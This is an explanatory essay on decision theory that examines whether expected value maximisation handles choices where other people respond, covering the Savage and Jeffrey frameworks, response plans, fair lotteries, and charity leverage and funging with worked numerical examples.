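# Maximising expected value when other agents respond

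## The claim and the ideas it uses

Expected value maximisation is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent lists the acts open to it, judges how probable each outcome of each act is, assigns every outcome a value, and takes the act with the highest probability-weighted average value. Economists and philosophers developed the rule mainly for a single agent facing events that don't respond to its choice, such as a farmer who has to plant before knowing the season's weather. In many decisions, though, the outcome depends on other people, who have their own aims and may respond to what the agent does. If a shop cuts its prices, its rival may cut prices too. If a donor pays for a clinic, the local government may build a road with the money it would have spent on the clinic.

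Perhaps cases in which other agents respond need no new rule. The agent can treat other people as part of the world, forecast how they will respond to each act, work out the consequences, including the harms to everyone, and then compare expected values as before.

Michael St. Jules took that position in the comments on David Manheim's (2023) post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Manheim complained that donors in that movement credit themselves with the difference their money makes but pay too little attention to how other funders decide and react. He had recommended using the Shapley value instead, a formula for dividing the credit for a joint result. St. Jules replied that a donor who chooses among her own acts by their consequences, including other people's responses,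 is "just maximizing expected utility". He contrasted this with choosing as though one could decide everyone's acts at once, which would be ideal if everyone shared the goal, but he thought that assumption was often unrealistic. For example, if outsiders already support a charity that has little room for more money, a new donor who assumes they share her goal may push their money into something far less useful, or even harmful.

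Manheim replied that the two of them agreed, except that much of the information needed to "just" maximise utility is unavailable. Five hours later, after conceding that the Shapley value was the wrong tool, he argued more forcefully that advising people to model others' behaviour better amounts to telling them to "get the correct answer". He added that act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own consequences, fundamentally fails for cooperation. Assessing either objection requires some terms from decision theory and game theory.

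### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. The rows are acts, the options open to the agent. The columns are states, full descriptions of whatever the agent is uncertain about and cannot choose. Each cell holds an outcome, everything the agent cares about that results from that act in that state. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of choosing whether to live on a boat. The boat is seaworthy in one state and unseaworthy in the other, and staying in her home town means life as usual in both.

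Write P(s) for the probability of state s, and v(a, s) for the value of the outcome that act a has in that state. The expected value of the act is the sum over all states:

EV(a) = Σ P(s) × v(a, s)

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Acts, states, and outcomes* gives the example of someone who can buy a painting to resell, with a 60% chance of gaining $20 and a 40% chance of losing $50. The expected value of buying is 0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × (−$50) = −$8, against $0 for not buying, so it is better not to buy. With these amounts, buying has a positive expected value only if the chance of a good resale is above 5/7, or about 71%. A resale needs a buyer, so the uncertainty is at least partly about what another person will do, but the expected value is calculated the same way as it would be for uncertainty about the weather.

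### The axioms of expected utility

The usual justification for averaging, rather than guarding against the worst case, goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) also founded game theory. They started with preferences between lotteries, which are prospects that yield particular outcomes with known probabilities. They then asked what conditions those preferences must meet for averaging to describe them, without assuming at the outset that people ought to average.

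The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the version now in common use, which has four axioms. Below, A ≼ B means the agent finds B at least as good as A, and A ~ B means she finds them equally good. The lottery {pA, (1−p)B} yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two prospects. For all A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
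- *Transitivity*: the comparisons line up in a single order. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- *Continuity*: a prospect that ranks between two others is exactly as good as some gamble on those two. If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 for which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third prospect into two others, in the same proportion, leaves their order as it was. For any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}.

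The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when she ranks lotteries by the average of some function u that gives each outcome a number. Theorists call u her utility function and the average her expected utility.

The proof constructs utilities from preferences. Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff most, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. The proof assigns Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. By continuity, some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. By independence, she can replace Bangkok with this gamble wherever it appears as a prize, so every lottery over the three cities is equivalent to some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff,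 and 3/8 is also the lottery's expected utility. Since she prefers a larger chance of Cardiff to a smaller one, she ranks lotteries by expected utility, even if she doesn't know the concept. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had more or less defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

Transitivity is probably the easiest to defend. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to get A back, which leaves her where she started but with less money. Completeness is harder to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

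The economist Maurice Allais put forward the most famous counterexample to independence in the 1950s. Suppose one of 100 tickets will be drawn. Most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Independence rules out this switch because, in each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. Nobody has settled whether the switch counts against the axiom or against the people who make it.

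### Probabilities from preferences

In these lotteries the probabilities are given as part of the prospect, and von Neumann and Morgenstern chose to interpret them as frequencies in a long run of trials. This interpretation works for a coin toss but not for whether a particular minister will resign if a particular newspaper prints a particular story, because that will happen at most once. In a footnote, they mention the alternative of deriving probability and utility together, and the statistician Leonard Savage published a full theory of that kind in 1954.

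Savage defines an act as a function that assigns an outcome (he called it a "consequence") to every state. The agent ranks acts without being given any probabilities. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the idea with bets on a horse race. One bet pays $100 if horse A wins, and another pays $100 if horse B wins. A person who picks the bet on A shows that she thinks A is more likely to win. This inference holds only if the $100 is worth the same to her whichever horse wins, and if she wouldn't switch horses when the prize shrinks to $10. Savage turned these conditions into axioms. Under his sure-thing principle, a counterpart to independence, if two bets pay the same amount when horse C wins, the size of that amount must not affect the choice between them.

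Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of acts satisfies his axioms, exactly one probability function over states, paired with a utility function over outcomes, represents her as maximising expected utility. The theorem applies even to a race that has already finished, as long as she does not know who won. Savage meant the axioms as a standard for people to meet, not a description of how they behave. Pawitan and Lee report that when he found that his first reaction to Allais's problem violated the axioms, he corrected the reaction.

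St. Jules's claim needs Savage's version, or something like it, because it is the one that attaches probabilities to single events, such as a named person's decision. (Whether another chooser's decision can properly serve as a Savage state is disputed.) But the probabilities it delivers are at most the agent's own, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions some philosophers' objection that the derived function need not match what she actually believes. The axioms also don't make her beliefs accurate, so a shopkeeper who is certain that his rival will never match a price cut can satisfy them all and still go bankrupt.

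### Whose interests count

The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences relate to one another, but not what the agent values. Suppose an act would bring the agent $20 and cost a neighbour $30. A selfish agent enters +20 in the table and goes ahead. An impartial agent, who counts a dollar the same whoever has it, enters −10 and refrains. Both agents can satisfy the axioms. Effective Altruism Concepts describes ethical decision-making as keeping the same structure of acts, states and outcomes, but filling the cells with ethical value, such as the number of lives improved, instead of personal gains and losses.

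So counting other people's costs is a further, ethical premise, and someone who accepts the axioms can reject it without contradicting herself. The selfish agent may still want to know about the neighbour's $30 loss, because it may lead the neighbour to retaliate. The loss matters to her only as evidence of what the neighbour will do.

An agent who does want to count everyone's welfare has to decide how to add it up, and the theorem doesn't help her. The holidaymaker's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 could just as well be 1, 4 and 5, since any utility function u represents the same preferences as a·u + b, where a is positive. Two people may rank every lottery identically even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they had no basis for comparing different people's utilities. They were also scornful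 of "the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number", arguing that nobody can maximise two functions at once and that anyone who has a weighted average in mind should state it. I think an impartial agent can accept this criticism, because she maximises one function, her own, in which other people's welfare appears with weights that she has to choose and defend.

The axioms also leave attitudes to risk open. Someone can choose to save 100 lives for certain over an even chance of saving 220 without breaking any axiom, even though the gamble saves 110 on average. Her utility rises less than in proportion to the number of lives saved. Maximising expected lives, or expected dollars, requires the further judgement that twice as many is twice as good.

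### Games, and why they seemed to need their own theory

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for playing. In the game below, Anna and Ben both sell bread from vans and must decide each morning whether to park at the station or in the square. Each moves once, without seeing the other's move, so a strategy is a choice of place. Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

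| | Ben: station | Ben: square |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: station | 1, 1 | 6, 3 |
| Anna: square | 3, 6 | 2, 2 |

A best reply is a strategy with the highest expected utility given a belief about what the others will do. If Anna is sure that Ben will be at the station, her best reply is the square, which gives her a utility of 3 instead of 1. If she is sure he won't be there, her best reply is the station, which gives her 6 instead of 2. If she gives probability q to his choosing the station, her expected utility is 6 − 5q at the station and 2 + q at the square, so the station is better when q is below 2/3. So far the problem has the same structure as the painting problem, with Ben in place of the buyer.

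A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. The bakers are in equilibrium if Anna goes to the station and Ben to the square, or the reverse. *The Nash Equilibrium* recounts John Nash's proof that every game with a finite number of strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. When the bakers randomise, they have a third equilibrium, in which each goes to the station with probability 2/3.

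Now suppose that Anna has no idea what Ben will do and thinks his two options are equally likely. The station then has an expected value of 3.5 for her and the square 2.5, so she drives to the station. Ben reasons the same way about her, so they meet there and earn 1 each, the lowest payoff in the table. Each relied on a probability they would have revised if they had thought a little about the other's reasoning, though neither broke an axiom or made an arithmetic mistake.

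Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought economics needed a theory of games to deal with this sort of difficulty. They compared Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with a participant in an exchange economy. Crusoe controls every variable that affects his satisfaction except things like the weather, which follow fixed statistical laws, so he can use their expected values in his calculation. His problem may be hard, but it is an ordinary maximum problem. The participant also wants the best result he can get, but his result depends partly on what other people do, which he doesn't control. They called his situation "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems".

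Von Neumann and Morgenstern also denied that probability could solve the problem for a participant in a social economy as it does for Crusoe, alone on his island. The variables that other people control reflect wills like the participant's own. He acts on what he expects them to do, and what they do depends on what they expect of him. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, similarly finds that expected utility maximisation becomes problematic when individuals have only partial control over the outcomes.

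The 1944 argument is too strong as a ban on assigning probabilities to other people's choices. It relies on defining probability as long-run frequency, and if an agent can assign a probability to a single event, Anna can assign one to Ben's choice. The argument still gives her a reason to base that probability partly on Ben's thinking about her, since an estimate that ignores it is likely to be bad. St. Jules can reply that this is only a reason to forecast carefully, to which Manheim can respond that nobody has yet explained how Anna should do so.

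The difficulty may be smaller in a market with many traders. Each may have so little influence on prices that everyone can take them as given and choose as Robinson Crusoe would alone on his island. Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped this would be true but refused to assume it. Large numbers of people can combine into trade unions or cartels, and a market of thousands may then become a negotiation among a few groups.

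## Setting up the decision: acts, other people's responses and outcomes

An agent who expects other people to respond can set up the calculation in five steps.

1. List the acts, including the act of doing nothing.
2. For each act, list the ways in which the other people might respond.
3. Describe the outcome of each act with each response, and give that outcome a value.
4. Judge how probable each response is after each act.
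5. Work out the expected value of each act and take the act with the highest.

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to help at a food bank on Saturday. Tom, who owns a van, may join in or stay out, and he will hear what Ruth is doing before he makes up his mind. Ruth cares about the people the food bank serves, and about Tom's time as well as her own. She values the four possible results like this:

| | Tom joins | Tom stays out |
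|---|---|---|
| Ruth helps | 10 | 2 |
| Ruth doesn't help | 6 | 3 |

Helping without Tom scores lowest because Ruth can't deliver anything without a van. She would spend the day sorting tins, which she thinks is worth slightly less than her Saturday.

Ruth might assume that Tom has a 50% chance of joining whatever she does. Helping then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.0, and not helping has 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so she helps. Helping has the higher expected value at any fixed chance above 20%.

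But Tom mostly turns up when he thinks the food bank is short of people. Suppose he has a 30% chance of joining if Ruth helps and a 70% chance if she doesn't. Helping is now worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and not helping is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1, so Ruth does better to stay at home. Someone who thought Ruth equally likely to help or not would be right to give Tom a 50% chance of joining. Ruth's mistake was to use 50% in both rows of the table, when Tom's chance of joining depends on her choice.

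### Why Tom's choice can't be a state

Ruth can't choose what Tom does, but she influences it, so "Tom joins" can't be a state in Savage's theory.

Savage introduced his sure-thing principle with a story that shows what goes wrong otherwise. A businessman is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win, and he would buy if he knew that the Republican was, so he concludes that he should buy. (Pawitan and Lee point out that the story fits the formal axiom badly. It is a better illustration of dominance, the principle that an act which does better in every state is the better act.)

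In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, the computer scientist Pearl (2016) discusses a variation by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which the election is for mayor and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city. Once the result is in, he would be glad to buy the property whoever had won, but buying it before the election may still be a terrible idea because it would make a Democratic win more likely.

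Suppose the property is worth 2 to him under either mayor, a Republican mayor is worth 8, and a Democratic mayor is worth 0. Buying is then better than not buying by 2 whoever wins. But if buying raises the Democrat's chances from 20% to 60%, its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, while the expected value of not buying is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4. Being better under each mayor guarantees that buying is better overall only if the probability of each mayor is the same whether or not he buys.

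Jeffrey proposed to apply the principle only where states are independent of acts. Pearl thinks this rules out too much. For example, people with a certain level of education may be more likely to seek a treatment, so education and treatment are statistically related even though the treatment doesn't affect education. He would exclude only cases where the act causally affects the state. The two conditions differ when a choice is evidence about something it can't affect, such as a prediction somebody has already made about that choice. "Tom joins" fails both conditions, because Tom decides partly based on what Ruth does.

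### Response plans as states

The same problem can arise when no one else is involved, as it does for a smoker deciding whether to quit. How long she will live matters to her decision, but smoking affects it, so it can't be a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Savage would need a different state, such as her body's propensity to react in a certain way to smoking, which she has whether or not she quits.

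The equivalent for Tom is a response plan, which specifies what he would do after each of Ruth's acts. He has two possible replies to each of her two acts, so there are four plans. The rows of this table show the states.

| Tom's plan | Probability | Value if Ruth helps | Value if Ruth doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always join | 0.25 | 10 | 6 |
| Never join | 0.25 | 2 | 3 |
| Join only if Ruth helps | 0.05 | 10 | 3 |
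| Join only if Ruth doesn't help | 0.45 | 2 | 6 |

The expected values are:

Helping: 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 2 = 4.4

Not helping: 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.45 × 6 = 5.1

Helping has the lower expected value because of the last plan. The other three plans together raise the value of helping, relative to not helping, by 1.1, but the 45% chance that Tom would come only if Ruth stayed away lowers it by 1.8.

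Tom needn't have thought about his plan, since it only describes what he would do. If he would toss a coin in some situation, the result of the toss becomes part of the state. The method does require that Ruth's act not change his plan. If she could phone him and plead, then helping and phoning would be a third act. Each plan would have to include a reply to it, which would make eight plans instead of four.

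In general, a person with m possible replies to each of n acts has m to the power n plans, so three possible replies to each of four acts give 81 plans. Ten people like Tom, each with four plans, have just over a million combinations of plans. That is too many for an agent to judge the probability of each one separately, so in practice the agent has to group people together or assume that some of them decide independently.

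According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a further, philosophical objection is more serious than the difficulty of finding suitable states. Savage infers an agent's beliefs from her preferences using the sure-thing principle, which is plausible only if she already regards the states as independent of her acts. Anyone who sets up the table therefore has to know some of her beliefs beforehand. This is a problem for an observer trying to measure Ruth's beliefs, but much less of a problem for Ruth, who can consult them herself.

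### Jeffrey's formula

Jeffrey's own theory, which he published in 1965, doesn't need states that are independent of acts. He values an act by averaging over the ways it might turn out, and he weights each of them by its probability given that act. If r stands for a possible response,

V(a) = Σ P(r | a) × v(a, r)

where P(r | a) is the probability of the response given act a, and v(a, r) is the value of the two together. This is the calculation that used 30% and 70% for Tom. Those figures also follow from the table of plans. If Ruth helps, Tom joins under "always join" and "join only if Ruth helps", which have a total probability of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If she doesn't, he joins with probability 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. The two methods agree as long as Ruth's choice tells her nothing about which plan Tom has.

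Jeffrey's formula requires far fewer probabilities. With three possible replies to each of four acts, Ruth would have to judge eight, two for each act, since the third follows from the other two. With response plans she would have to judge 80. The formula also makes it easy to see how far off her estimates can be before a different act becomes better. If she is confident of the 70%, helping becomes the better act only if Tom's chance of joining her is above about 39%.

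She can also choose the level of detail, because Jeffrey doesn't distinguish between final outcomes and uncertain prospects. She can treat "Tom joins" as a single item, or split it into Tom joining cheerfully and Tom joining but complaining all day, and average over the two.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that connects Jeffrey's formula to preferences, but unlike Savage's theorem, it doesn't yield a unique probability function. Two functions can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two events is more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since they have traditionally distrusted talk of beliefs that can't be inferred from preferences. Jeffrey also came to think that his formula doesn't always give the right answer. Skyrms (1990) recounts that he was convinced by cases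 in which an act is evidence about a state that it does nothing to bring about. Ruth's decision isn't one of these cases, because Tom reacts to what she actually does.

Jeffrey's formula is usually more convenient for a decision like Ruth's. But the response plans contain information that the 30% and 70% leave out. Suppose that Tom's choice always depends on Ruth's, with a 0.3 chance that he joins only if she helps and a 0.7 chance that he joins only if she doesn't. His chances of joining are the same as before, and so are the expected values of 4.4 and 5.1. Now suppose that Ruth would particularly hate to keep him away, so she takes 2 off the value of helping whenever Tom stays out but would have joined if she hadn't helped. The expected value of helping falls to 4.4 − 0.45 × 2 = 3.5 under the original plans, and to 4.4 − 0.7 × 2 = 3.0 under the new ones. Ruth can therefore ignore what Tom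 would have done otherwise only if it doesn't affect how she values the outcome.

### What an outcome should include

*Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea 2025) gives an example in which it does make a difference. A man is arguing with his friend Barbara. He can stay, leave and slam the door, or leave quietly. If he stays, Barbara will either shout at him or make her point without raising her voice. He is determined to leave, but he would like to slam the door if she would have shouted, and to leave quietly if she wouldn't have.

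Perea treats the man's strategies as the acts and Barbara's strategies as the states. Her strategies here are response plans, since they describe what she would do if he stayed. In one version of the example the man's utilities are:

| | Barbara would shout | Barbara wouldn't shout |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Leave and slam the door | 6 | 2 |
| Leave quietly | 5 | 4 |

If he assigns probability q to her being ready to shout, his expected utility is 2 + 4q for slamming the door and 4 + q for leaving quietly. He slams the door if q is above 2/3.

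Game theorists usually define an outcome as the sequence of actions the players actually take. By this definition there are four outcomes here, and slamming the door is a single outcome whatever Barbara would have done. The man then seems to care about something besides the outcomes of his acts. If outcomes also include what Barbara would have done, there are six, and his choice depends only on outcomes.

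An agent who cares only about what happens can still have different utilities for the same act in different columns of the table. Perea starts with a version that has 3 in place of the 6. Slamming the door then has utility 3 in the left-hand column and 2 in the right, and leaving quietly has 5 and 4. Adding 1 to every number in the right-hand column makes the two columns match in both rows. This can't change any choice, because it raises the expected utility of all three acts by the same amount, whatever the man believes about Barbara. So this version of him can be someone who cares only about what happens. With the 6, no such adjustment works, because slamming the door is better than leaving quietly by 1 in one column and worse by 2 in the other, and adding a constant to a column doesn't change those gaps.

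Perea uses the example to separate two meanings of consequentialism, the idea that an agent should evaluate acts only by their consequences. Under *preference-based consequentialism*, the agent's ranking of two strategies depends only on how probable each strategy makes each outcome, given her beliefs. *Utility-based consequentialism* requires a single set of utilities for outcomes such that, whatever she believes, she ranks strategies by their expected utility. Anyone who meets the utility-based condition also meets the preference-based one, but Perea shows that an agent can meet the preference-based condition without meeting the utility-based one.

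His counterexample has three players. The first player has three strategies, here called A, B and C, and the other two players' strategies combine into four states. Each cell gives the outcome, from z1 to z8, followed by the first player's utility.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z1, −1 | z3, 0 | z1, 1 | z4, 0 |
| B | z5, 0 | z2, 0 | z6, 0 | z2, 0 |
| C | z7, 0 | z7, 0 | z8, 0 | z8, 0 |

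She is indifferent between z7 and z2 in state 2, and between z2 and z8 in state 4, which suggests that z7 and z8 are equally good. But she prefers z7 to z1 in state 1, and z1 to z8 in state 3, which suggests that z7 is better than z8. No single set of utilities for the outcomes fits all four comparisons.

She is still a preference-based consequentialist, but only because the condition never constrains her. It would constrain her if two different beliefs gave the same outcome probabilities under each of the two strategies she was comparing. That can't happen in this game, because the outcome probabilities under any two strategies determine the probabilities of all four states.

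Perea proves that the two notions coincide in three kinds of game, if outcomes record only what the players really do:

- the player in question has only two strategies
- everyone observes all earlier choices
- there are only two players, and both remember what they have done and learned

The proof also assumes that expected utility represents the player's preferences, and that none of her strategies is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some.

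This is reassuring for someone in Ruth's position, because her decision about the food bank meets all three conditions when any one would be enough. More importantly, she gives values to outcomes first and then averages them, so she automatically satisfies the stronger notion. The gap matters more to a theorist who observes a player's choices in a larger game with hidden moves and assumes that utilities attached to the final results can explain those choices.

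If outcomes can include what Barbara would have done, it is hard to say what should be left out of them, although Savage's theorem does place formal restrictions on how outcomes can refer to states. Someone who switches in Allais's problem, for example, might say that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a different outcome from winning nothing otherwise, because it comes with regret. If the table lists these as different outcomes, the switch no longer violates independence. But if redescribing outcomes can make any choice consistent with expected utility theory, the theory gives no grounds for criticising anyone's choices.

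The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two ways of responding. Some philosophers accept only those distinctions between outcomes that an agent could reasonably care about. Others use the theory only to organise a description of somebody's beliefs and desires, not as a standard she could fail to meet. The second response does little to help someone make a decision. She could instead ask whether she cares about the extra feature in other decisions. If Ruth really minds keeping Tom away, she should be willing to give something up to avoid it on other occasions too, including those where this concern doesn't support what she already wanted to do.

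An outcome can also include moral facts about the act. If Ruth could get Tom to come by lying to him, "Tom joins because Ruth lied" can have a lower value than "Tom joins". Many philosophers have fitted duties and promises into a theory in which only outcomes matter this way. Absolute prohibitions are harder to fit in. Suppose Ruth treats killing an innocent person as worse than any amount of other harm. Driving to the food bank carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, so if she refuses to do anything that raises the chance of killing someone, she will hardly be able to do anything.

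### Fair chances

Fairness raises a different problem, because it sometimes seems to depend on the chances people had, whatever they end up with. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe a planner who has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. Many people think that she should draw lots. Compare that with simply giving the kidney to patient 1, where the two states are the two equally likely results of the draw:

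| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots | Patient 1 gets it | Patient 2 gets it |
| Don't draw lots | Patient 1 gets it | Patient 1 gets it |

It is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, so the two options have equally good outcomes in every state. By a principle called state dominance, this makes the options equally good, so drawing lots can't be an improvement.

Independence implies the same result. Let A be the outcome in which patient 1 gets the kidney and B the one in which patient 2 does. If A and B are equally good, then by independence the planner can swap one for the other inside a lottery without changing the lottery's value. So an even chance of A or B is as good as an even chance of B or B, which is B for certain.

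The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967 against John Harsanyi, who had argued from the axioms of expected utility that society should maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Segal illustrates it with numbers in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*. Each person gets a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving it to either person produces a total of 1. A coin flip gives each an expected utility of 1/2, which also totals 1, so on Harsanyi's view the flip is no better than giving the kidney to either person directly.

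Mark Machina later gave a similar example of a parent who strictly prefers to flip a coin when two children want something she can't divide. Fudenberg and Levine's *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (2012) generalises these cases by showing that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with independence.

If the planner were worried only about how a patient would react to being passed over without a draw, she could add responses such as a complaint or a lawsuit to the table, each with a probability and a value. Her preference conflicts with the axioms when she thinks the draw is better even though nobody will react differently.

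The philosopher John Broome responds by including fairness in the description of the outcome. "Patient 1 gets the kidney after a fair draw" is then better than "patient 1 gets the kidney because the planner picked him", and state dominance no longer makes the two options equal. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but object that it leaves open how exactly to describe the outcomes, and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. They prefer a theory in which people can value chances in their own right. On their analysis, this theory explains the preference for drawing lots under a wide range of assumptions. Rank-dependent theories, in which the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible ones, explain it only under quite specific assumptions.

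Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, ask more generally which kinds of concern for other people expected utility can accommodate. They compare a game Alice plays against Bob with a situation in which she has the same options and could win the same amounts of money, but chance takes Bob's place and nobody else gets anything. They call her utility in the game her *game utility* and her utility in the other situation her *selfish utility*. The difference between them is her *social utility*, which measures how much better or worse things are for her because Bob is there.

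In their example Alice and Bob each choose left or right, and these are their winnings in money, with Alice's first:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: left | 0, 20 | 10, 0 |
| Alice: right | 30, 0 | 0, 20 |

Bob chooses by flipping a coin. Alice dislikes unequal expected winnings and loses 1 unit of utility whenever they differ. Her expected winnings are 5 if she goes left and 15 if she goes right, while Bob's are 10 in both cases. If she also flips a coin, both have expected winnings of 10 and she loses no utility.

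| Alice's strategy | Expected winnings (Alice, Bob) | Selfish utility | Social utility | Game utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5, 10 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Right | 15, 10 | 15 | −1 | 14 |
| Coin flip | 10, 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

For Alice's game utility to be an expected utility, the coin flip must be worth 9, the average of 4 and 14. Her social utility from the flip is 0, so her selfish utility from it must also be 9, which is 1 less than the average of her selfish utilities of 5 and 15. She can therefore combine her concern for equal chances with expected utility in the game only if, when she is on her own, she dislikes randomising by exactly enough to cancel out her liking for it when Bob is involved.

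Ismail and Peeters prove that this holds generally. If Alice's game utility is an expected utility, then her selfish utility is also one if and only if her social utility is *bilinear*. This means that her social utility from any pair of randomised strategies is the probability-weighted average of her social utilities from the definite results. The proof is short because subtracting one average from another leaves an average of the differences.

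The theorem is compatible with many ways of caring about other people. For example, Alice can lose 1 unit whenever she and Bob end up with different amounts. All four results in the game are unequal, so she would lose that unit whatever she did, even if she flipped the coin. But she can't value equality in their expected winnings for its own sake if she follows expected utility both with Bob and without him. Ismail and Peeters stress that this conflict disappears if her selfish preferences offset her social ones. This is mathematically correct, but it would be a strange coincidence in a person, and Alice would still violate expected utility whenever she decided alone.

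A planner who wants to keep the axioms and still draw lots for the kidney therefore needs something like Broome's answer, and must then decide how much a fair draw is worth. Suppose she values a successful transplant at 1 and a fair draw at 0.1, and the transplant would certainly succeed without a draw. She should draw lots if the delay lowers the chance of success by less than 10 percentage points, and otherwise pick a patient without one.

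## Counting what others do and what it costs them

Ruth could put a value on each result at the food bank directly, because there were only four. A charity deciding how to spend a million dollars has to work out the value of each result from smaller parts, including what other people would otherwise have done with their own money and time.

The charity needs to know the counterfactual impact of the act, which is the value of the world if it acts minus the value if it doesn't, with everyone else behaving as they would in each case. A common mistake is to imagine the world without the act but with everyone else still doing what they did. Suppose Tom will come only if Ruth stays at home. Ruth helps, so Tom stays away, and the result is worth 2. If Ruth imagines staying at home with Tom still absent, she gets a value of 3 and concludes that helping made things worse by 1. But if she had stayed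 at home, Tom would have brought his van and the result would have been worth 6, so helping made things worse by 4. In the table of response plans, the correct comparison is always between two values in the same row.

### Leverage and funging

Suppose a charity is thinking of spending $1m on bednets, which protect people from the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and that each dollar spent on bednets produces 1 unit of value. If the charity goes ahead, another funder will add $400,000 to the project. Otherwise, that funder will spend the money on something that produces 0.6 units per dollar.

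| | Charity buys bednets | Charity does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the charity's $1m | $1.00m | $0 |
| Value of the funder's $400,000 | $0.40m | $0.24m |
| Total | $1.40m | $0.24m |

The charity's impact is $1.40m − $0.24m = $1.16m worth of bednets. Drawing in other people's money like this is called leverage. If the charity claimed the whole $1.4m, it would be assuming that the funder's money would otherwise have done nothing, while claiming only $1m would mean assuming that the funder would have bought bednets anyway.

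Leverage can also reduce a charity's impact. If the funder's alternative does $1.50 of good per dollar, the $400,000 would have done $0.6m of good elsewhere. The charity's impact is then $1.4m − $0.6m = $0.8m, which is less than if nobody had joined in.

Funging (from "fungibility") means displacing other people's money. Suppose that without the charity, a government would have put $0.5m into the bednets. Because the charity pays, the government spends that money on something worth 0.7 per dollar, or $0.35m. The charity's impact is $1m + $0.35m − $0.5m = $0.85m. If the government's other project were worth 1.2 per dollar, the impact would be $1.1m, so displacing money isn't always bad.

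The same formula covers all these cases:

Impact = X + Y × (1 − a)

X is what the charity spends on bednets, Y is the resulting change in other people's spending on bednets, and a is the value per dollar of their alternative. Y is positive for leverage and negative for funging.

When nobody knows what the other money would do, setting *a* to zero is cautious only for funging, as Ben Millwood pointed out in a comment on *The fungibility question* (2024), an article by GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donors' money to them. In the examples above, it would lower the impact from $0.85m to $0.5m in the funging case, but raise it from $1.16m to $1.4m in the leverage case. A GiveWell employee replied that GiveWell does give displaced money a value in its models. For example, it values money displaced from the Global Fund, a large international funder of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria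 programmes, at about 4.5 times as much per dollar as cash given to poor people.

The charity usually can't be sure how the funder will respond. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the funder adds the $400,000, which it would otherwise spend on something worth 0.6 as much per dollar, and a 50% chance that it ignores the charity. The expected impact is then 0.5 × $1.16m + 0.5 × $1m = $1.08m.

That figure compares buying bednets with leaving the $1m unspent, but the charity could also fund something else. Suppose its next-best project is a vaccination programme. It should buy the bednets if the programme is worth $1.05m, but choose the vaccines if it is worth $1.10m. At $1.05m, bednets are better as long as the chance of a response is above about 31%. The charity must also estimate how others would respond to the vaccination programme, since counting leverage for only one project would favour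 whichever one it had studied more closely.

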